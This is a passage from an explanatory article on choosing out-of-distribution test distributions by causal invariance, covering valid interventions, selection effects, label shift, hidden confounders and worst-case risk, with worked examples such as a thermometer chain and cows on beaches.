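# Choosing test distributions by causal invariance: valid interventions and the unknown causal graph

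## Causal graphs, interventions and shifted test data

A predictive model in machine learning estimates an outcome, such as the species of an animal in a photograph, from a set of inputs, such as the pixels. Developers fit the model to training examples whose outcomes they know, then count its errors on separate test examples. Usually they shuffle one data set and hold part of it back for testing. Both parts then come from the same population, so the error on the held-back part is a fair estimate of the error on further data from that population. It can be a poor estimate of the error on other populations, because the model may rely on associations that hold in this data set but not in another hospital, country or year.

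An obvious remedy is to change the *test distribution*, the population from which the test examples come. A test is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when that population differs from the training one. There are endlessly many other populations to choose from, but most make useless tests. One principled way to choose, which comes from the theory of causation, is to change how the inputs arise while leaving alone the process that produces the outcome.

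### The limits of a random split

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separate the two classes: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position. A classifier using any one of them would pass a test on held-out images from the same collection. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the stars and moons. A larger random sample would not have exposed this, because the extra images would have had the same arrangement.

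The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured a failure of this kind with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use in the wild. They trained a classifier on images from some locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from new locations. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. A classifier given only the cropped animal had lower errors (8.14% and 19.56%), but its error still more than doubled at the new locations.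 The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same data as one of two collections for studying geographical shift. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, lists optimistic estimates as a fault of random splits.

The camera traps also show why "use different data" is too vague an instruction. A new location changes the scenery, light, camera type and camera angle all at once, so an error rate of 41% alone does not show which change caused the errors. Some shifted tests do not even have a right answer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing a model on white noise after training it on natural photographs is technically an OOD test, though no correct output exists. They argue that a good OOD test needs a clear shift in distribution, a well-defined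 intended solution, and difficulty for most current models. These criteria are sensible, but they leave the tester to decide what the intended solution is, and difficulty alone does not make a test useful. If the labels "cow" and "camel" are swapped in the test set, every competent classifier will fail, but that failure does not show a flaw in the classifier. A tester therefore needs a reason to think that a model *ought* to have withstood the change.

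### Cows, camels and the background

The standard illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which is also the name of a training method (IRM). In a collection of photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these photographs can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

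This is a thought experiment, not a result from a trained classifier. An earlier version of the beach cow example appears in the camera-trap paper, where Beery and colleagues ran three photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled the cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. Three photographs are too few to show how common this failure is.

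Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data sets together can hide signs that an association may not last. For example, the cows in one data set might stand in pastures 80% of the time, and those in a second, taken in another country, 90% of the time. Cows and green backgrounds are strongly associated in both, but the difference in strength is a sign that the association may not last. If the two data sets are shuffled together and split at random, each part has the same mix of countries and the difference disappears. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, did something similar when they mixed the writers evenly between training and test sets.

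Most people would consider the beach photograph a fair test, but not the exchanged labels, seemingly because a cow moved to a beach is still a cow. Stating that reason precisely requires some terminology.

### Models, graphs and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise that is independent of the noise in the other equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, leaving out the noise. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether there is meat on the grill.

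The direct causes of a variable are called its *parents*, and Pa(Y) denotes the parents of an outcome Y. The parents of the flame are the gas level and the igniter. The knob is not a parent of the flame because it affects the flame only through the gas level. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each parent to the variable it directly causes. On the grill, one chain of arrows runs from knob to gas level to flame to cooked meat. The graph must be acyclic, which means that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The graph contains less information than the equations, since an arrow from gas level to flame shows that the flame depends on the gas level but not how.

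A *mechanism* is the equation that produces a variable from its parents or, when there is noise, the variable's conditional distribution given its parents. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and the physics of that effect should be nearly the same in Austria and Switzerland, although the distribution of altitudes differs. The distribution of temperature given altitude therefore carries over nearly unchanged from one country to the other. The distribution of altitude given temperature does not carry over in this way, because it also depends on how many stations are on mountains.

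An *intervention* replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the gas level or the igniter, but the meat still cooks according to the flame, and the knob stays where it was. The new mechanism can be a constant, a different function of the same parents, or the old function with different noise. An intervention can change only the variables whose mechanisms it replaces and those that the arrows lead to from them. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) illustrates this with the altitude and temperature of a city. Lifting the city into the air would change its temperature, but turning on the heating in every house would hardly change its altitude.

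An *environment* is a data set collected under one set of conditions. The theory treats it as the result of one intervention, even if nobody intervened on purpose. The Austrian stations form one environment and the Swiss stations another, with different mechanisms for altitude but the same mechanism for temperature. This treatment assumes that a change to one mechanism neither alters the others nor gives information about them, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. No theorem guarantees that the principle holds in a given case.

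*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary way of training, pools all the training data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on them. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a car insurer who prices policies by the predicted probability of a claim. The number of safety features and the colour of the car both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. ERM does not distinguish between the two, so the fitted model will use colour if it lowers the average error on past policies. Customers who can look up the price on a website may then choose a different colour to get a smaller premium, without changing their probability of making a claim.

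### An example with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a small numerical model in which one can work everything out by hand. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, an outcome Y, and a positive number s that sets the amount of variation:

- X1 is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s.
- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise of variance s.
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The graph is the chain X1 → Y → X2, so X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. For example, X1 could be a town's altitude (suitably scaled), Y its temperature, and X2 the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer.

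Intuitively and algebraically, a thermometer reading is a better predictor of temperature than altitude is. Arjovsky and colleagues derive the weights below for the best linear predictor from each choice of inputs, and the mean squared errors follow from the same equations.

| Inputs used | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Mean squared error | Error at s = 10 | Error at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
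| X1 only | 1 | 0 | s | 10 | 20 |
| X2 only | 0 | s/(s + ½) | s/(s + ½) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

X1 cannot account for the noise that enters at Y, which has variance s. X2 contains that noise because it is a copy of Y with further noise of variance 1 added. Predicting Y from both variables instead of X1 alone therefore divides the error by s + 1, or by 11 when s is 10, even if X2 has no influence on Y.

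If we train by ERM on pooled data from two environments of equal size, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20, we get the same result as for a single environment with s = 15, because the variances and covariances that determine the weights are all linear in s. The weights are 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. This predictor will score well on a random split of the pooled data, with an expected error of about 0.94, against 15 for the rule that predicts Y from X1 alone. But only the rule based on X1 has the same weight for every value of s.

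In this literature, X2 is a *spurious feature*, meaning that its association with the outcome can change even if the process behind the outcome does not. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the outcome (temperature) does cause the input (the thermometer reading). Anything that disturbs the thermometer therefore changes the association between them.

### Changing the inputs and keeping the outcome's mechanism

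The proposal is to choose test distributions by intervening on the mechanisms of the inputs while leaving the mechanism of Y in place. In the three-variable model, the tester may replace the equation for X1 or X2 but must keep the rule that Y equals X1 plus noise. If the thermometer sticks at zero, so that X2 = 0 whatever the temperature, then with s = 10 the ERM predictor's mean squared error rises from under 1 to about 18.8, while the error of the rule based on X1 stays at 10. Because the relation between Y and its cause is the same as in training, the tester can trace the increase to the predictor's use of X2. The same criterion allows the cow on the beach and the driver who picks another colour, but it excludes the exchange of labels, which changes the outcome itself. Arjovsky and colleagues call such permitted interventions *valid*, under conditions that also let the noise in Y vary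 within a finite range, as it does here whenever s changes.

All of this assumes that the tester knows which arrows exist, but data from one environment may not determine them. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of stork frequency, which predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and without further assumptions, observations of the two quantities fit all three graphs equally well. The three-variable model has the same ambiguity. Suppose that, for a fixed s, X2 is drawn first with variance 2s + 1, Y is X2 multiplied by 2s/(2s + 1) plus noise of variance 2s/(2s + 1), and X1 is half of Y plus noise of variance s/2. This reversed chain generates the same joint distribution as the original, but X2 is now the cause of Y and X1 is the effect. A tester who believed in the reversed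 chain would therefore fault a model for relying on X1.

Common sense is enough to tell the causal direction for thermometers, but it helps less with photographs, where the inputs are pixels and nobody supposes that one pixel causes the next. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) argues that the causal assumptions are unlikely to hold for raw pixels in the cow and camel problem, though they might hold for hidden variables behind the images. The direction of the arrow between image and label is also disputable. In the dialogue that closes the IRM paper, one student reports the view that a handwritten digit is an effect of what the writer had in mind, which makes the pixels effects of the outcome, like X2. The other student replies that the labels in most image collections come from people looking at the pixels, which would make the pixels parents of the label.

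## Which interventions are valid

Two definitions of a valid intervention are in use. Under both, a tester may change how the inputs arise, but the definitions differ on how much of the outcome's mechanism has to stay the same. The definition in the IRM paper relaxes an older, simpler one.

### The strict definition

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, require the outcome to have the form Y = g(Pa(Y), noise) in every environment. The function g and the distribution of the noise must be the same everywhere, and the noise must be independent of the parents. The inputs may have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the environments result from interventions on variables other than Y. An experimenter may even redraw the arrows among the inputs, but may not touch the equation for Y. (They wanted a statistical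 procedure for finding the causes of Y, but the definition is useful without it.)

Equivalently, the conditional distribution of Y given its parents must be the same in every environment. If the equation is the same, so is this distribution. Conversely, if the distribution is the same, one can construct a common equation by drawing a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting Y to that quantile of the distribution.

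The condition refers to all of the outcome's parents because the outcome may not have a stable relation to its indirect causes or to an incomplete set of its direct causes. On the gas grill, for example, the knob setting helps to predict the flame only until someone disconnects the gas. Disconnecting the gas is still a valid intervention, because it changes the gas level but not the flame's own mechanism.

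The idea is much older than machine learning. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) traces it to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

### Letting the noise vary

The three-variable model does not satisfy the strict definition, because the noise in Y has variance s, which differs between the two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to allow such differences, because noise levels vary in real problems and do not affect the best rule for predicting Y from its parents. Their definition, which I will call the IRM definition, has three conditions:

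- The causal graph remains acyclic.
- The expected outcome given its parents, E[Y | Pa(Y)], stays the same.
- The variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

The most important condition is that the intervention leaves the expected value of Y given its parents unchanged. Under squared error, this conditional expectation is the best prediction from the parents, so the best rule also stays the same. More noise makes that rule less accurate but does not make another rule better. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the conditional median, which skewed noise can shift without changing the mean, so the best rule can change.

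Limiting s to a finite range makes it possible to compare predictors by their worst-case risk. The rule that predicts Y from X1 has a mean squared error of s. If s could grow without limit, every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk. Arjovsky and colleagues note that one can drop this condition by subtracting a baseline from the error in each environment. A baseline also helps in interpreting test results when the range is finite. If s rises from 10 to 20, the error of the rule based on X1 doubles only because Y has become harder to predict.

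A change in noise can also make a good test. If s falls to 0.1, the error of the ERM predictor fitted to the two training environments is still about 0.88, because the thermometer's noise enters its predictions. The error of the rule based on X1 falls to 0.1.

The graph has to be acyclic because a loop through Y can change the relation between Y and its parents even if Y's equation stays the same. Suppose that X1 is the heating level in a room instead of a town's altitude, and that a thermostat sets X1 to half of the reading X2, plus noise of variance s. The arrows now run from X1 to Y to X2 and back to X1. If the values settle into an equilibrium, X1 depends partly on the noise in Y. With s = 10, the slope of Y on X1 is then about 1.2 instead of 1. Peters and colleagues also exclude loops through Y, but their condition allows some feedback among the inputs, so a ban on all cycles is stricter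 than necessary.

The two definitions are equivalent when Y is a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The expected value of Y is then the probability that Y equals 1, which determines the whole distribution, including the variance. An intervention that preserves the expectation of Y given its parents therefore preserves the distribution of Y given its parents. The extra freedom in the IRM definition matters for numerical outcomes, such as temperatures or severity scores.

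### A fixed mechanism, not a fixed outcome

A valid intervention can change the outcome Y, as long as it leaves the process that produces Y alone. Intervening on a cause of Y will usually change Y, as it should. If a tester sets X1 to 5 in the three-variable model, the average of Y rises from 0 to 5, but Y still equals X1 plus noise, so the intervention is valid. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) assumes that no intervention changes the equation for Y, but it permits interventions on Y's parents, which change how often each parent value occurs and not how Y depends on those values. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) likewise rules out only interventions that act on Y directly.

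An intervention can be invalid even if the outcomes look the same overall. Suppose an intervention replaces Y's equation with Y = −X1 + noise. Y still has mean 0 and variance 2s, but the expected outcome at X1 = 5 has changed from 5 to −5, so the intervention is invalid. Comparing the distribution of outcomes in the training and test data therefore cannot establish whether an intervention is valid.

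Validity also does not require the relation between Y and *all* the inputs to stay the same. That requirement is the assumption of *covariate shift*, which *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) describes as a change in the distribution of the features with the conditionals unchanged. If the inputs are exactly the parents of Y, a strictly valid intervention produces covariate shift. If the inputs include an effect of Y, such as the thermometer reading, a valid intervention can change how Y relates to the inputs as a whole, as the stuck thermometer did.

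### A checklist

Given a proposed test set, a tester can work through four questions:

1. What are the parents of Y, including any that nobody has recorded?
2. Which equations does the change replace? If it replaces only equations for other variables and creates no loop, it is valid under both definitions.
3. If it affects the equation for Y, including the way people assign labels, is the expected outcome still the same for every value of the parents, and is the noise still bounded? If so, it is valid under the IRM definition.
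4. Did anyone pick the examples in a way that depends on Y or its effects? If so, the tester has to check the expected outcome among the chosen examples, since the selection may have changed it.

The verdicts for some common changes are as follows.

| Change in the test data | Strict definition | IRM definition |
|---|---|---|
| A new range of X1 | Valid | Valid |
| X2 set to a constant | Valid | Valid |
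| New annotators who give the same scores on average but vary more | Invalid | Valid |
| New annotators who score higher, or a new definition of the label | Invalid | Invalid |
| Only examples in which Y and X2 are both above zero | Invalid | Invalid |
| Resampling to change the share of positive labels | Invalid | Invalid |

**Giving X1 a new range** replaces only the equation for X1. But Peters and colleagues compare the conditional distributions only at values of the parents where both exist. If all the training towns lie below 1,000 metres and all the test towns above 3,000, no data can confirm that the same relation holds at both heights. If it does, the test is valid, but a model might fail it because it extrapolates poorly rather than because it relies on a spurious feature.

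**Setting X2 to a constant** is valid, and the stuck thermometer was an example. Arjovsky and colleagues allow even a constant of 1,000,000, so validity does not depend on realism. With that constant, the ERM predictor, which has a weight of 15/16 on X2, would predict a temperature of more than 900,000.

**New annotators.** If people provide the labels, they are part of Y's mechanism. Suppose they rate the severity of a skin condition from 0 to 10. If a new team gives the same ratings on average but is less consistent, only the noise changes, but if it scores everything a point higher, the expected outcome changes. With yes-or-no labels, even random errors break the condition. If the new team flips 10% of labels at random, a photograph that was always labeled "cow" now gets that label with probability 0.9.

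In the IRM paper's dialogue, one student treats the pixels as parents of the label and expects the relation between them to be stable, provided that the annotation process is nearly deterministic and shared across environments. A tester can often keep the process the same by having the original annotators label the new examples, or at least by using the original instructions. Changing the definition of the label is worse, because the model is then tested on a different task from the one it was trained on.

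### Choosing examples instead of changing them

Most testers pick examples from a larger collection rather than intervening on a variable. Picking examples in which a variable has a certain value can have a very different effect from setting the variable to that value.

In the three-variable model with s = 10, the expected temperature in towns where X1 is 5.5 is still 5.5 if the thermometer sticks at zero. If a tester instead selects days on which a working thermometer read zero, the expected temperature in those towns is only 0.5, because a zero reading in a town that is normally much warmer suggests an unusually cold day. (The weight on X1 is 1/(s + 1), as in the earlier table of best linear predictors.) Both test sets have X2 = 0 throughout, but only the one with the stuck thermometer comes from a valid intervention.

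Selection on Y and X2 together usually has the same defect. If an archive keeps only the days when the temperature and the reading are both above zero, the expected temperature at X1 = 0 rises from 0 to about 2.7. One exception is discarding every day when the reading is more than one degree from the true temperature. This selection depends on both variables, but it filters only the thermometer's noise and does not change the relation between X1 and Y.

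Peters and colleagues give a safe rule for splitting data, which also applies to filtering. One may condition on any variable except Y and its descendants, which are the variables reached by following the arrows from Y. For example, the rule allows choosing towns by altitude but not by thermometer reading. Arjovsky and colleagues cite this result when they warn that splitting a data set on arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance one is looking for.

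I think the cow-on-the-beach test is still valid in most cases, even though a tester will probably find such photographs by searching an archive, which selects on both the label and the background. If the animal's shape almost completely determines the label, a cow-shaped animal is a cow both before and after selection, and there is hardly any noise in Y for the selection to distort. The danger is much greater for outcomes that remain uncertain given their causes, such as whether a patient will recover.

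### Changing the share of positive labels

Suppose that 10% of the patients in a data set have a disease. A tester keeps all of them but only one in nine of the healthy patients, which raises the share of positive labels to 50%. If the disease has parents in the graph that don't fully determine it, this resampling distorts the relation between parents and outcome, as other selection on Y does. A patient whose causes gave a 0.5 probability of disease in the original data has a probability of 0.9 in the resampled data.

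The problem remains even if Y has no parents, although there is then no relation to distort. Without parents, E[Y | Pa(Y)] is E[Y], the share of positive labels. The mechanism for Y is therefore the frequency of the disease, which the tester has changed from 0.1 to 0.5.

Practitioners nevertheless treat this as an ordinary kind of shift, called *label shift*, in which the frequency of the outcome changes while the distribution of the inputs given the outcome stays the same. Goddard and Xiang associate it with the anticausal setting, in which the inputs are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are of a disease. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) names covariate shift and label shift as the assumptions of early work on generalising to new populations. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for evaluating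 robustness, deals with a related change, in how often the label occurs in each data source.

Label shift is common and well worth testing for, but a drop in performance under it does not necessarily mean that the model has learned something spurious. Suppose that a diagnostic test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have the disease, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it. If half of them do, the same result means a 90% chance. No fixed rule can give the right probability in both populations, so a model that is right in the first and wrong in the second may only need to be adjusted for the higher rate of disease.

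The share of patients with a disease at a new hospital can sometimes be calculated without diagnosing anyone. If a test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, the share of positive results is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), where p is the share of patients with the disease. If half of the results are positive, p must be 0.5. Goddard and Xiang generalise this calculation by carrying it out at each value of the other relevant inputs, which allows the mechanism of the outcome Y to change between environments. They consider it too restrictive in practice to require that this mechanism be fully invariant. Their method did better than the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, on simulated data and on data from a light tunnel, a physical apparatus in which experimenters can intervene on an optical system. But the method still assumes that the mechanism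 of some effect of Y is invariant. In the hospital example, this means that the accuracy of the test must stay the same.

A tester who wants more positive labels can validly get them by changing the causes instead. For example, a sunnier region will have more skin cancer because people there get more sun, but the risk at a given level of exposure stays the same.

### When a cause is hidden

Both definitions refer to the parents of Y, whether or not anyone has measured them. This matters most when a hidden variable affects both an input and the outcome. Let H be a person's general health, X the amount of exercise they take, and Y their fitness, all in suitable units:

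- H has variance 1.
- X = H + noise of variance 1.
- Y = X + H + noise of variance 1.

The data contain only X and Y. The variance of X is 2 and its covariance with Y is 3, so the slope of Y on X is 1.5. An extra unit of exercise raises fitness by 1. People who exercise one unit more also tend to be healthier, which adds another 0.5 to their fitness on average.

Now suppose a tester assigns the amount of exercise by lottery, keeping its variance at 2. Exercise is then independent of health, and the slope falls to 1. The lottery replaced only the equation for X. Given both parents, expected fitness is still X + H, so the intervention is valid under both definitions. But the observable relation between X and Y has changed. The best rule in the original data, which predicts Y as 1.5X, has a mean squared error of 1.5 there and 2.5 after the lottery. Predicting Y as X gives an error of 2 in both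 cases.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) calls interventions of this kind *confounding-removing*. According to *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), if even one of them is allowed, the causal rule (here, the slope of 1) has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

Checking whether the observed relation changes is therefore not enough to tell whether an intervention is valid. Suppose the lottery goes ahead, but the effect of exercise on fitness also rises from 1 to 1.5 and the variance of the noise in Y falls to 0.5. If all the variables are Gaussian, X and Y then have the same joint distribution as in the original data. This intervention is invalid because it changes how fitness depends on exercise and health. A tester who looked only at X and Y would accept it and reject the lottery alone, which is valid.

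Some hidden variables don't cause this problem. If health affected fitness but not exercise, it would be part of the noise in Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* also allows hidden variables that act on the inputs, as long as they do not confound the outcome.

A hidden variable can also cause trouble by lying between an input and the outcome. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned from data on hospital patients that those with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But the developers wanted the model to help decide whom to admit, and for people who have not yet had such care, its conclusion about asthma is dangerously wrong.

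Whether this change of setting is a valid intervention depends on which variables the graph includes. If it includes intensive care as a parent of death, a new admission policy replaces only the equation for intensive care, and the intervention is valid. If it includes only pneumonia, asthma and death, the same policy changes how death depends on its parents, and the intervention is invalid. The test is worth running either way, because the danger to patients is the same. But only the fuller graph explains the failure, and it also suggests a remedy. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a model with access to intensive-care status could have used a relation that does not vary with the admission policy.

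The validity of an intervention cannot be confirmed from the observed data, so testers have to rely on knowledge of how the data arose. Peters and colleagues had this knowledge in their study of 1,479 yeast strains, because experimenters had deleted a single known gene in each. When they looked for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out any strain missing that gene. Kostin and colleagues, in an example about predicting skin cancer in two patient populations, assume as prior knowledge that nothing has intervened on the disease itself. For most data sets not designed as experiments, a tester has to make the same assumption and defend it with knowledge of the subject.

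## Which valid interventions expose a flawed predictor

A valid intervention can still fail to expose a flawed predictor. If the intervention does not disturb the association that the predictor relies on, the predictor will do as well as it did in training, even if that association is spurious. The three-variable model is simple enough that we can work out which interventions fail in this way.

Let s = 10, and suppose a developer fits least squares to both inputs. The fitted predictor gives a weight of 1/11 to X1 (altitude) and 10/11 to X2 (the thermometer reading), and its mean squared error is 0.91. The *causal predictor*, which uses only the parents of the outcome, predicts that Y equals X1 and has a mean squared error of 10. The tester wants to know whether the fitted predictor depends on the thermometer, and whether that dependence could do harm.

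### Test errors in the three-variable model

Let N_Y be the noise in Y (variance 10) and N_2 the thermometer's noise (variance 1). Since X2 = Y + N_2 and Y = X1 + N_Y, the error of the least-squares predictor is

Y − (X1 + 10·X2)/11 = (N_Y − 10·N_2)/11,

which has variance (10 + 100)/121 = 0.91. X1 cancels out because the two weights add up to 1. A tester can therefore choose towns at any altitude, or spread them over a hundred times the range, and the error stays at 0.91. The causal predictor's error is N_Y, so it stays at 10.

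There is a more general reason for this. The probability of a temperature given both inputs is proportional to P(Y | X1) × P(X2 | Y), and neither factor depends on how X1 arises. In larger graphs too, if the data contain every relevant variable, the distribution of Y given all the inputs depends only on the mechanism of Y and the mechanisms of the variables that Y directly causes. A model that has learned this distribution remains the best available predictor on every valid test that leaves those direct effects of Y alone. To catch it out, a tester has to change how at least one of them arises. (Hidden variables make an exception, as the exercise lottery showed.)

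In the three-variable model, the only effect of Y is the thermometer reading, and there are several ways to change it:

- **More noise.** If N_2 has variance v, the least-squares error is (10 + 100v)/121. It reaches 10, the error of the causal predictor, at v = 12.
- **A constant offset.** If the thermometer reads d units too high, the error is (10 + 100(1 + d²))/121, which reaches 10 when d is about 3.3.
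- **A stuck reading.** If X2 = 0, the prediction is X1/11 and the error is 10·X1/11 + N_Y. Its variance is 1000/121 + 10 = 18.3. (The earlier figure of 18.8 was for a predictor fitted to two environments.)
- **A reversed reading.** If X2 = −Y + N_2, the error is (20·X1 + 21·N_Y − 10·N_2)/11, with variance 8510/121 = 70.3.

| Change in the test data | Least squares on both inputs | Causal predictor |
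|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 10 |
| Variance of X1 raised to 1,000 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Variance of the noise in X2 raised to 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| X2 = Y/2 + noise | 5.9 | 10 |
| Variance of the noise in X2 raised to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| X2 = 0 | 18.3 | 10 |
| X2 = −Y + noise | 70.3 | 10 |
| X2 = 0 and variance of X1 raised to 100 | 92.6 | 10 |

Every change in the table is valid under both definitions. But a valid test is *informative* about a predictor only if the predictor's error on that test depends on whether the predictor uses a spurious feature. The test that changes only X1 is uninformative.

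The last row shows that changes to X1 can help expose a flawed predictor. Once the thermometer is stuck, the least-squares predictor can barely distinguish high towns from low ones, so a wider spread of altitudes makes its error much larger.

### Dependence and harm

When the variance of the thermometer's noise rises to 5, the least-squares predictor's error increases from 0.91 to 4.2. Nothing else has changed, so this is good evidence that the predictor depends on X2. But it is still more than twice as accurate as the causal predictor. A tester who only ranks the two predictors will therefore miss the dependence, while one who only compares each predictor with its own training error may reject the more accurate one.

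Which tests are informative also depends on the predictor. A predictor that uses the thermometer alone, with the best weight of 20/21, has an error of (Y − 20·N_2)/21. This error contains X1 because the predictor shrinks every reading slightly towards the average of the training towns. Changing only X1 therefore affects the predictor, but only slightly, and the variance of X1 has to rise from 10 to 4,000 before the error reaches 10.

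*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) draws a similar distinction for yes-or-no outcomes. Its model has one input whose relation to the outcome never changes and a second input, the shortcut, whose correlation with the outcome varies between data sets. Let g be the correlation of the stable input with the outcome. If the shortcut's average correlation in training exceeds g, then logistic regression with a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions as the shortcut alone. If the shortcut's correlation in the test set is r, the classifier is wrong in a share (1 − r)/2 of cases, while the stable input would be wrong in (1 − g)/2, so the classifier does worse than the stable input only when r is less than g.

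Li ran simulations with g = 0.55 and a training correlation of 0.80. In this setting, a classifier that uses only the stable input is wrong 22.5% of the time. A classifier that follows the shortcut is wrong 15% of the time on test data with a shortcut correlation of 0.70, so the shortcut still helps. If the correlation is −0.30, the same classifier is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Both tests leave the outcome's mechanism unchanged.

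Li also considers a stable input that predicts the outcome perfectly. Logistic regression still gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the stable input. If the shortcut reverses, the classifier's scores get worse, but it still makes no mistakes. A tester would therefore need to look at the classifier's confidence, because counting errors cannot reveal its dependence on the shortcut.

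### The worst case over all interventions on the inputs

The causal predictor has an error of 10 in every row of the table, while the other predictor's error has no upper limit. This illustrates a general result about worst-case risk, which is a predictor's largest expected loss over a stated set of test distributions.

In the three-variable model, if a predictor aX1 + bX2 has nonzero b, the tester can make its error arbitrarily large by fixing X2 at a large enough value. If b is zero, the error is (1 − a)² times the variance of X1, plus the variance of N_Y. Unless a = 1, the tester can make this arbitrarily large too, by increasing the variance of X1. So the causal predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0, is the only one whose worst-case risk is finite, as Arjovsky and colleagues note.

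*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states the general result for linear causal models. If the test distributions include every intervention on any variables other than Y, the causal coefficients give the lowest worst-case squared error.

But the interventions do not have to be extreme. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that a single intervention that removes confounding, such as the exercise lottery, is enough. The causal rule is the most accurate one after the lottery, and its error before the lottery is no higher, so no other rule can have a lower worst-case risk. The stuck thermometer has the same effect in the three-variable model. If X2 is always zero, no predictor can have an error below 10, so none can have a lower worst case than the causal predictor's 10.

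### What the worst-case result assumes

One assumption is that the interventions can destroy the information in every spurious feature. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample. The outcome is a fair coin toss with no causes in the model, so the causal predictor can only give heads a probability of ½, with a squared error of 0.25. A sensor reports the toss, and a switch sets its quality. In one position the sensor is always right, and in the other it is wrong with a probability p below ½. An adversary controls the switch but not the sensor. A predictor that uses the sensor can keep its squared error at or below p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if p is 0.1. Ignoring the sensor would therefore be a mistake, even though it is an effect of the outcome and interventions change its reliability.

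A simpler case is an effect of Y that nobody can alter. If the thermometer is sealed and nothing else can affect its readings, there is no reason to leave it out. Kühne and colleagues study the *stable blanket*, a set of inputs made up of the parents of Y, the direct effects of Y that interventions cannot alter (either directly or through another effect of Y), and the other parents of those effects. They prove that a predictor using this set is at least as accurate as one using only the parents of Y, whatever the intervention.

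Another simulation used an adversary, a neural network that chose interventions within a given limit. The predictor that used all the inputs was accurate under weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the limit grew. In a linear model, the errors of the parent-based and stable-blanket predictors did not change, and the stable-blanket predictor was the more accurate of the two.

The result also covers only interventions on the inputs, not changes in hidden variables. In the exercise example, suppose everybody's general health improves by t units. This intervention is valid because it replaces only the equation for health. The causal rule, which predicts that fitness equals exercise, now has an error of t² + 2. The ordinary least-squares rule, with its weight of 1.5, has an error of 0.25t² + 1.5, which is lower for every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in their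 own example, where a rule based on the direct causal effect did worse than least squares at every size of shift in the hidden variable.

Finally, the causal function has to be known at the values that occur in the test. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if it could be any continuous function, no method can guarantee good predictions outside the range of the training inputs, because the data do not determine the function there. But suppose its slope never exceeds K, no test input is more than a distance δ from the training range, and all the interventions are confounding-removing. Then any function that has the same slope limit and matches the causal function on the training range has a worst-case risk at most 4δ²K² above the best possible.

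### When the interventions have a limit

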